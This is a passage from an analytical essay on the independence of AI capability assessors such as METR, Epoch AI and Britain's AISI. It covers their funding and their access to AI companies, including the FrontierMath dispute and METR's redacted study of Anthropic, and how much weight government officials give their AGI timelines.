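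The next surprise may also come from the way people measure AI. Cotra points out that most year-long projects are bundles of tasks that each take a few weeks. If AI could reliably do 80-hour tasks, teams of AI agents might divide up a project of any length, and AI would complete year-long projects much sooner than METR's trend implies. She doubts this will fully work, since splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

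The 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and superforecasters 1 per cent. On the four AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual results an average chance of only 9.7 per cent. That record is a reason to doubt their 99 per cent confidence that Bostrom won't affirm it, though it doesn't make AGI by 2030 likely.

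## How independent the assessments are

Officials who trust an outside assessment over an executive's timeline rely on the assessor being free to contradict the company, and that freedom has limits. An assessor may need the company's money or its permission to test a model, or may hope to work there one day. Governments can stop their own institutes from publishing. Even assessors without these constraints may have taken their numbers from the same source.

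### Who pays

METR relies on donations. It has never accepted funding from an AI company and refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. Its donors include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AISI, and it earns a little from advising the European AI Office. However, AI companies give METR extensive free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive because METR runs AI agents all day.

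Epoch AI takes money from companies. Its published client list, *Funders*, includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, along with Britain's science department and the European AI Office. Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, and when choosing partners it considers whether it will keep full editorial control. It also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares so that it will have more to spend if AI becomes very important. These investments gain value when investors believe AI executives' claims.

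Most of Epoch's money comes from grants. Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given about $47.8 million of the $50 million in donations whose amounts Epoch discloses. Epoch could probably survive losing OpenAI as a client more easily than losing this donor. Coefficient Giving has also made large grants to the Forecasting Research Institute and to RAND, so three of the assessors share a major funder.

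Some of these donors have also invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the company's first big funding round in 2021. He has given Epoch $600,000 and is the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports both Epoch and METR. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, invested in the same round, as did Eric Schmidt, the co-founder of Schmidt Sciences. METR's rule on donations, as stated on its website, covers companies' employees but not their investors.

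There is no sign that any of these donors has asked for a particular result. A more realistic worry is that many of them give money because they think advanced AI may arrive soon and be dangerous, which is also what Dario Amodei says. Refusing Anthropic's money therefore doesn't protect METR from all pressure towards early dates. But METR's results don't always favour early dates. In 2025, it found that AI tools made experienced programmers 19 per cent slower on their own projects, which a donor expecting AGI by 2027 probably wouldn't have predicted.

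Some evaluators disagree with refusing company money. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay, as in larger, established industries. Companies already pay the auditors who check their books. But the law requires large companies to have an audit, whereas an AI company that dislikes its evaluator can usually do without one.

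### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch's most serious funding dispute was over its mathematics test, FrontierMath. Epoch released the test in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the problems, compared with about 2 per cent for earlier models. Epoch disclosed the funding the same day.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions, so critics asked whether it had trained o3 on them.

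Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied in January 2025 that Epoch had made a mistake and should have pushed harder for the right to tell its contributors. The contract had prevented Epoch from naming OpenAI until around the time of o3's launch. He said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch withholds the solutions to 50 problems, and a model that had memorised the other answers should do noticeably worse on those 50.

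The public version of o3 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it in April 2025. Epoch said the gap could have innocent explanations, such as OpenAI using more computing power or a different selection of problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI cheated, and Epoch published a figure that embarrassed its client. But Epoch's editorial control hadn't helped readers during the six weeks, earlier on, when they didn't know that OpenAI was the client. Those readers included officials, and FrontierMath later supplied some of the expert forecasts in the *International AI Safety Report*.

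### Permission to test

An evaluator that takes no money from a company still needs the company's consent to examine its internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the terms on which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. They couldn't veto the report, an improvement on earlier arrangements that required METR to submit certain evaluations for approval.

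The companies could withdraw at any point before they approved the use of their private information, and METR would not tell anyone. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part and left because it disliked what METR was finding.

METR is unusually frank about how these relationships affect its work. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. It objected to redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions. The omissions may not matter much for judging whether AI agents are dangerous, but they matter more to an official who has heard different dates from Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis and wants to know whose company is further ahead.

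AISI also needs developers' consent. The British government gave it no legal power to demand a model, so it tests under voluntary agreements. Leaving model names out of its published charts may be one of the conditions of access, although AISI also has a good reason not to publicize which model is best at hacking.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR had much greater access to Anthropic later in the year. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff studied whether AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed around 15 employees and examined records of training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The other material it saw included test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one, according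 to a METR list quoted by Mowshowitz. METR took no payment, but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

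The figure depends on how METR analyses the scores. Other choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says the lower figure may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors probably played a part in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

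Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR reports that the redactions removed most of the evidence it had found most informative. They covered estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and key intermediate measures. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that its findings depended on hidden evidence, and published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

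The public therefore has benchmark results that could fit a speed-up of 1.1 or 2.9, and METR's statement that the hidden evidence supports a figure of about 2. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so that evidence doesn't settle the figure either.

Anthropic also cancelled part of the study midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. That part was meant to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR disclosed the cancellation and acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

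The study still gave the public information that a more distant assessor couldn't have. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". As Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR read the private version of the same report. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

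Both of Anthropic's statements were true, but the public one sounded much more reassuring. The company was also playing down the speed of AI, whereas people usually suspect executives of exaggerating it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

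Anthropic widened METR's access two weeks before the study ended. It announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment in its offices, and Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, as 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

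Anthropic's own standard is that an evaluator should hold no shares in the company and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part, but the operational part is harder to meet for evaluators who use the company's laptops, desks and models. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a consulting firm that sells services built on Claude and so has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success.

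### Who does the work

Few people understand frontier AI well enough to assess it, and many of them have worked for the companies that build it. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano led a safety team at OpenAI, then founded the research centre that METR grew out of, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute.

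People also move the other way, into industry. Besiroglu left Epoch in 2025, a few months after the FrontierMath dispute, to co-found a company that aims to automate all work. Rishi Sunak, who set up AISI as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025.

An assessor who hopes to work for the company she is assessing is more worrying than one who left it years ago, because she could lose the chance of a job by writing something unwelcome. In METR's study of Anthropic, one team member had been discussing a job with the company, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

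Former employees can also be the harshest critics. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected refusing to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the demand. He went on to lead the *AI 2027* team. He has shown his independence more convincingly than most people in the field, yet he expects AI to advance about as fast as the executives do, so an assessor can be independent of a company and still agree with it.

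Company staff also review official reports. The peer reviewers for GO-Science's 2026 scenarios included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Francesca Rossi of IBM. Legg has said for more than a decade that human-level AI has about an even chance of arriving by 2028. Rossi led a 2025 study in which about three-quarters of the AI researchers surveyed thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. An official who discounted both reviewers because they work in industry would lose two nearly opposite views.

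The *International AI Safety Report* also had industry reviewers. It marks sources written by AI companies with an asterisk, so readers can see which claims come from an interested party. But the asterisk only covers authorship, so METR's study of Anthropic wouldn't get one, even though the company supplied nearly all the evidence and decided how much of it to publish.

### Political control

The British government commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, and AISI houses its secretariat, so Britain pays for the staff who organise a report that other governments are supposed to trust. The authors' full discretion over the content is a safeguard. Governments approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line, which gives any of them a chance to weaken a sentence. No government has that chance with Yoshua Bengio's report, although whoever commissions a report decides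 whether there will be another one.

AISI is closer to ministers, because it is part of the science department. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and said it would concentrate on security and crime rather than bias or freedom of speech. This changed what AISI measures, though it didn't falsify any result. The same department has signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to bring investment and AI services to Britain. A harsh finding about one of these companies would be awkward for ministers, even if none of them tried to suppress it.

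The American centre, CAISSI, has had a much harder time. Its staff have reported informally to the White House, according to two anonymous former officials cited in an Associated Press story that ABC News published in November 2026. Some critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

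The centre is also short of leaders who could resist pressure. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute now fills in. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a story in The Information that three senior officials would report to the White House's science and cyber directors. That account also relies on unnamed officials.

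A government can mislead readers without changing any findings if it chooses which ones to publish. For example, if the centre tests ten models, finds that five are improving faster than expected, and publishes only the other five results, every published sentence can be true and a reader will still conclude that progress is slow. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped releasing its reports. It isn't known whether anyone has changed a finding.

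### Three reports from the same data

The assessors supply each other with figures, money and staff time.

| Assessor | What it supplies | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Time horizons | *International AI Safety Report*, OECD, GO-Science, AISI |
| Epoch AI | Figures on computing power and other trends | *International AI Safety Report*, OECD, GO-Science |
| | Work on a software benchmark | METR |
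| Forecasting Research Institute | Forecasts | *International AI Safety Report* |
| OECD | Scenarios | *International AI Safety Report* |
| AISI | A secretariat | *International AI Safety Report* |
| | Help with scenarios | GO-Science |
| | Funding | METR |

Reusing the same studies is partly normal research practice, since it would be wasteful for every office to time programmers itself. But an official who finds the same conclusion in three reports may think that three teams have confirmed it independently.

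Suppose three reports estimate how quickly AI's time horizon doubles, and all of them use METR's data. The data are typically wrong by two months because of the tasks METR chose. Each team's own analysis adds a typical error of one month, unrelated to the others'. Errors from unrelated causes combine by their squares, so one report is typically wrong by:

√(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.2 months

If each team had collected its own data, averaging the three reports would have reduced the error to 2.2 ÷ √3, or about 1.3 months. But averaging can't reduce an error that all three share. It only shrinks the part that comes from the teams' own analyses:

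√(2² + 1² ÷ 3) ≈ 2.1 months

An official who reads all three is therefore barely better informed than one who reads a single report. A general formula gives the number of independent reports to which they are equivalent:

equivalent number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The three reports have 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8, of their squared error in common, so they are worth 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.8), or about 1.15, independent reports. Ten reports with the same share of common error would be worth only about 1.2.

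The *International AI Safety Report*, GO-Science and AISI all gave METR's seven-month doubling time, although recent progress had been faster. Checking the report against either of the others would not have revealed the discrepancy.

AISI and Lyptus Research provided better evidence for the faster pace by running their own cyber tests. They didn't use METR's software tasks, but they did use its method, so any flaw in the method could affect all three results. A ministry with a limited budget would gain far more from a new set of measurements than from a fourth report on the existing ones.

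### Distance or disclosure

Defenders of the present system argue that an assessor with no ties to the industry would know too little to be useful. METR's founder, writing in a forum post as elizabethbarnes, explains that METR has to compete with AI companies for staff because the companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models. Access is probably even scarcer than expertise, since a university could hire good people and still have no way to see an unreleased model.

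The Anthropic study supports this defence of close ties between assessors and companies. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores of internal models made that argument hard to believe. An assessor who kept its distance from Anthropic would not have seen those scores.

Access hasn't stopped METR from publicly disagreeing with Anthropic either, as it did over the early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had also published a review of what Anthropic's February report said about the risk from automated research, and expected the company to update the public version.

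One view is that assessors should disclose their ties and let readers make allowances. Disclosure works best when readers can act on it. For example, someone who learns that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath can look for a similar result on another test. Disclosure works less well when assessors disclose that most of the important evidence is missing, because readers can't tell whether to raise or lower METR's estimate.

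People also aren't very good at allowing for an adviser's conflict of interest. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't correct for it enough. Unlike those advisers, METR's staff have reputations to protect, but an official who reads "METR took no payment" may well scrutinize its assessment less than she should.

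Disclosure is still much better than nothing, and it is all that most governments can get. A legislature can do more, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full study. Members of Congress could then compare the redacted evidence with METR's conclusion without publishing anything that would help a competitor.

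## How much weight officials give them

Officials can praise an independent assessment without changing what they do, so it helps to distinguish four levels of weight. The finance ministry that wants to subsidise 5,000 trainee accountants cites GO-Science's scenarios if a civil servant mentions them in a footnote, and endorses them if the minister welcomes them in a speech. It uses them in planning if officials test the subsidy against each scenario to find out where it fails. The scenarios change its decision only if it then pays for 2,000 trainees when it would otherwise have paid for all 5,000.

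Evidence of the weight officials give an assessment gets weaker at each level, from citations to effects on decisions. Citations are easy to count, but nobody can observe what a government would have done without the assessment, and even ministers may not know.

### Citing and endorsing

A government can cite an assessment without committing to much. *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page that Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources updated in June 2026, repeats the finding that AI progress up to 2030 could slow, continue or accelerate dramatically. The department concludes that developers, researchers and policymakers need appropriate risk management. It could have drawn the same conclusion from any one of the three paths, and it doesn't connect the finding to any of its own policies.

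Endorsing an assessment commits a government to little. Countries back the *International AI Safety Report* by nominating someone to its advisory panel, but the report states that it doesn't necessarily represent their governments' views. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition, and neither gave a date for anything AI might do. The report allows for slow, steady and very fast progress, so a minister can endorse it whether or not they privately believe Amodei's dates or anyone else's.

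### The missing American member

The same countries backed the 2025 and 2026 editions of the *International AI Safety Report*, except that the United States did not back the second. The 2025 edition lists 30 countries, with Saif Khan of the Commerce Department representing the United States (Bengio, 2025). The other 29 all nominated someone again in 2026. Bengio has confirmed that American officials commented on earlier drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final version. The Commerce Department didn't respond when a journalist asked about the decision, and the government has given no public reason.

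Politics seems the most likely explanation. Less than three weeks after the report came out, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In the same speech, he recalled Vice President Vance's attempt a year earlier to turn the conversation from safety to opportunity (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

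But the United States also signed the summit's Delhi Declaration, along with China and the rest of the G7, after not signing the previous summit's statement (Brookings, *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*). The administration was therefore willing to sign some international texts on AI. Without a stated reason, it's impossible to tell whether it objected to the report's contents, objected to safety as a subject, or saw a research summary as a first step towards global rules.

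American officials have other sources. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Israel Hayom (2026), the White House has asked leading developers to voluntarily submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release, but it hasn't published the details. These tests can show officials what the next model does, which helps them spot new dangers but is much less useful for estimating when AGI will arrive. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every four months, it grows by only about 19 per cent during 30 days of early access (2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19).

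Officials can also question the heads of AI companies directly and ask follow-up questions, which they can't do with a written report. In the summer of 2026, the G7 brought the heads of AI companies to the leaders' table at Évian, France. Within about six weeks, the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which drew on a report by the UN's own scientific panel (Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026)).

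### The health department's baseline

The best evidence that officials use these assessments in planning comes from Britain. The Government Office for Science writes that its scenarios have been "used widely across government", and 13 departments and agencies contributed to workshops for the 2026 set. The office has some reason to overstate how widely its own scenarios are used, but it also describes one case in detail, at the Department of Health and Social Care.

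The department began with the six critical uncertainties and removed one. It treated high AI capability as a baseline assumption, because it thought the question for health and care was how Britain would deploy, govern and benefit from advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. It then adapted four of the others:

- Access became a question of whether the system has the infrastructure and skills to use AI on a large scale, and whom it would depend on.
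- Security became a question of whether rules can manage the risks without making Britain less competitive.
- Adoption covered how deeply AI enters the system, and whether this builds British capability or ties the system to one supplier's platform.
- Global cooperation covered whether Britain builds its AI or buys it, and how much say it has over international standards.

Labour displacement, the sixth uncertainty, isn't on the department's list, although officials did examine effects on the workforce within each scenario.

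The department kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and dropped Slow Burn and Open Frontier. It extended all three further into the future to make them more extreme. Officials then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector about whether the results were credible, and revised the scenarios in response.

There are reasonable arguments for this. Bank regulators test banks against a deep recession without predicting one. Doctors take more than a decade to train, so a health system has reason to think about very capable AI long before it arrives. GO-Science also invites departments to adapt its scenarios, and a team with limited time may learn more from three detailed scenarios than from five superficial ones.

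Banks are a poor comparison because slow AI progress can also hurt a health service. Hospitals that followed Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists would now be short of them. A test that assumes capable AI can't reveal this kind of mistake. The department kept adoption as an uncertainty but dropped Slow Burn, the only scenario with very low adoption. Adoption is low in that scenario partly because public opposition deters some uses in healthcare.

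A made-up decision shows what the assumption can do. Suppose the department can cancel a training scheme for staff who process medical records. This saves £50 million if AI can do the work by 2030, but costs £150 million in temporary staff if it can't. Cancelling is worthwhile only if the chance of capable AI is high enough:

break-even probability = 150 ÷ (150 + 50) = 75 per cent

If officials consider only futures in which the AI arrives, cancelling will always look right. They will be acting as though the chance of its arrival were above 75 per cent, without anyone having to defend that number.

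All three remaining scenarios reach AGI by 2030, as GO-Science's glossary defines it. A plan that runs only to 2030 and uses this baseline is therefore assuming that AGI arrives by then. That is close to the executives' view and far from the view of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who gave AGI about a one-in-five chance by 2039. The same assumption is much easier to defend for plans that run to 2045, and the department did extend its scenarios beyond 2030. I think the exercise is a sound way to find out how advanced AI might strain the health service, but a poor basis for any saving that depends on AI arriving on time. GO-Science doesn't name a health policy that changed as a result.

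### Two statements about timing

In April 2026, Liz Kendall, the British science secretary, publicly based her view of how quickly AI would advance on an independent assessment. She and the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis wrote to business leaders that new AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that once took rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*). According to Computer Weekly, Kendall cited AISI's finding that Anthropic's Mythos was substantially better at cyber offence than any model AISI had tested before. She also cited its estimate that capabilities were doubling every four months, down from eight. She expected capabilities to increase rapidly over the next year and wanted the country to "plan accordingly".

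Kendall named the assessor, the rate and the period, which most executives do not do. At the new rate, capabilities double every four months, or grow eightfold in a year. Kendall went further than AISI, which warned a month later that its curve was neither a prediction nor a law. AISI had measured the length of cyber tasks, but she referred to "frontier model capabilities", which could mean anything a model does. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* uses the same phrase.

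It's less clear that the estimate changed a decision. The government recommended protective steps to businesses, which is a smaller commitment than a new law or budget, and the arrival of Mythos might have prompted a letter anyway. AISI is also part of Kendall's own department, so she was using in-house evidence. Comparable public cases from other governments are hard to find, though some may exist.

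The European Commission is an example of the opposite. When Ursula von der Leyen said in May 2025 that AI would approach human reasoning the following year, she was arguing for a more flexible EU budget. In the speech, as published by EACCNY, a European-American business group in New York, she complained that 90 per cent of the budget was allocated in advance under a plan from 2019 and 2020, and gave changing expectations of AI as an example of why nobody can plan spending that far ahead.

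Scientists asked the European Commission where its president's claim about AI came from. According to their open letter, reproduced in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), the Commission disclosed after a lengthy process that she had relied on statements by Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The scientists called these statements marketing. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) counts 73 signatories, and RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports that they wanted her to withdraw the claim and seek impartial evidence. They also warned that repeating such assertions could distort EU policy, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*.

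The Commission's president used the executives' view in her speech even though the EU had endorsed an independent assessment, the first *International AI Safety Report*, published four months earlier. The EU's member of the report's advisory panel, Juha Heikkilä, worked at the Commission's own AI Office. The report described experts as divided about the pace of progress, which would have suited her argument for flexibility better than a date.

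Her claim has held up better than the scientists probably expected, because AI solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. That doesn't make company statements a good source, since she couldn't have known which of them would prove correct. She might also have asked for a flexible budget without mentioning AI, since the old plan predated the full-scale war in Ukraine.

### What American officials believe

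Officials also act on beliefs they never attribute to anyone. The best public evidence of these beliefs so far is a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) questioned 111 people between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87 per cent worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. This appears to be the survey behind the headline about dozens of officials who feared losing control of AI.

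Survey respondents gave an early date, a best guess and a late date for the emergence of "AGI-like" systems, meaning AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median best guess was 2032, and 80 per cent expected such systems by 2035. The median date for AI that significantly surpasses people in all domains was 2038, although 20 respondents said it would never come.

These officials are much closer to the executives than to the largest expert panel. Their median is about three or four years later than Hassabis's range of 2028 to 2029, and 18 years earlier than the panel experts' 2050, which assumes that AGI arrives this century. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that the officials' dates are close to those of professional forecasters, but they support this with the *AI 2027* team's model and the easier of the two Metaculus questions. They don't mention the Forecasting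 Research Institute's panel in that comparison, although two of the four authors work at that institute.

The sample can't show what share of American officials hold these views. The institute sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. People who find AI important were probably more likely to reply, and 93 per cent of those who did had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. If everyone who didn't reply expected AGI after 2035, the share expecting it by 2035 would fall from 80 per cent to about 25. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, also published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it's safe. This may have affected who wanted to take part, though their answers could still be sincere.

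The survey does show that people well beyond the companies expect AGI early. Dozens of people who have worked on American security expect it by 2035, though their colleagues may disagree. The survey can't show how much power these people have, because the 87 per cent includes former officials, who no longer make government decisions.

In their written answers, many respondents said the government lacked the expertise to check what companies told it, and some complained that it had no independent way to test models. One feared that this would let companies shape policy for profit. Although respondents distrusted the industry's claims in general, they mostly accepted a timeline close to the industry's and said that the security community underestimates how fast AI is improving.

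### Little influence, or influence out of sight?

Officials seem to care more about having a single number that a minister can repeat in one sentence than about whether it is a probability. Kendall used AISI's doubling time, which came without a probability, while no government is known to have based a decision about AGI on the many probabilities the Forecasting Research Institute publishes. The lack of probabilities in so many assessments is therefore probably not the main reason officials give them little weight.

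Slow publication better explains how much weight officials give these assessments. The first *International AI Safety Report* was finished on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI announced striking results from its o3 model before the report came out in January. Bengio had to add a note warning that AI had gained abilities since the text was written. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* warned that parts of its 2023 work might "soon become dated", but it was not published until April 2025.

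A report's length probably matters less to officials. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* was shorter than the first, with its conclusion starting on page 146 instead of page 214, but it lost a government's backing. Ministers have staff to read long reports for them, and both editions have summaries.

Some decisions also don't depend on the date. In its January 2026 AI strategy, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, the Pentagon says that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend. An official who believes this will hurry whether AGI is expected in 2028 or 2050. When the date does matter, officials may have no procedure for acting on it. Several of the survey's respondents noted that the government has no threshold or process for turning a warning sign into a decision.

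Defenders of the assessors reply that the assessors have most of their influence in private, and some evidence supports this. AISI shared its results mostly in private for its first two years, and the British health department had worked with the new scenarios before the public first saw them in June 2026. Ministers rarely explain which briefing changed their minds, so speeches and laws will always understate the effect of good advice.

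This defence is plausible, but company lobbying is mostly private too, and executives probably get more time with heads of government than METR does. If the assessors are credited with private influence, the companies have to be as well. The Commission's disclosure is one of the few cases in which outsiders learned what an official's date was based on, and it pointed to the companies, though one case can't show what is typical. Researchers could learn more by asking other governments for the papers behind their statements on AI timing, starting with Kendall's.
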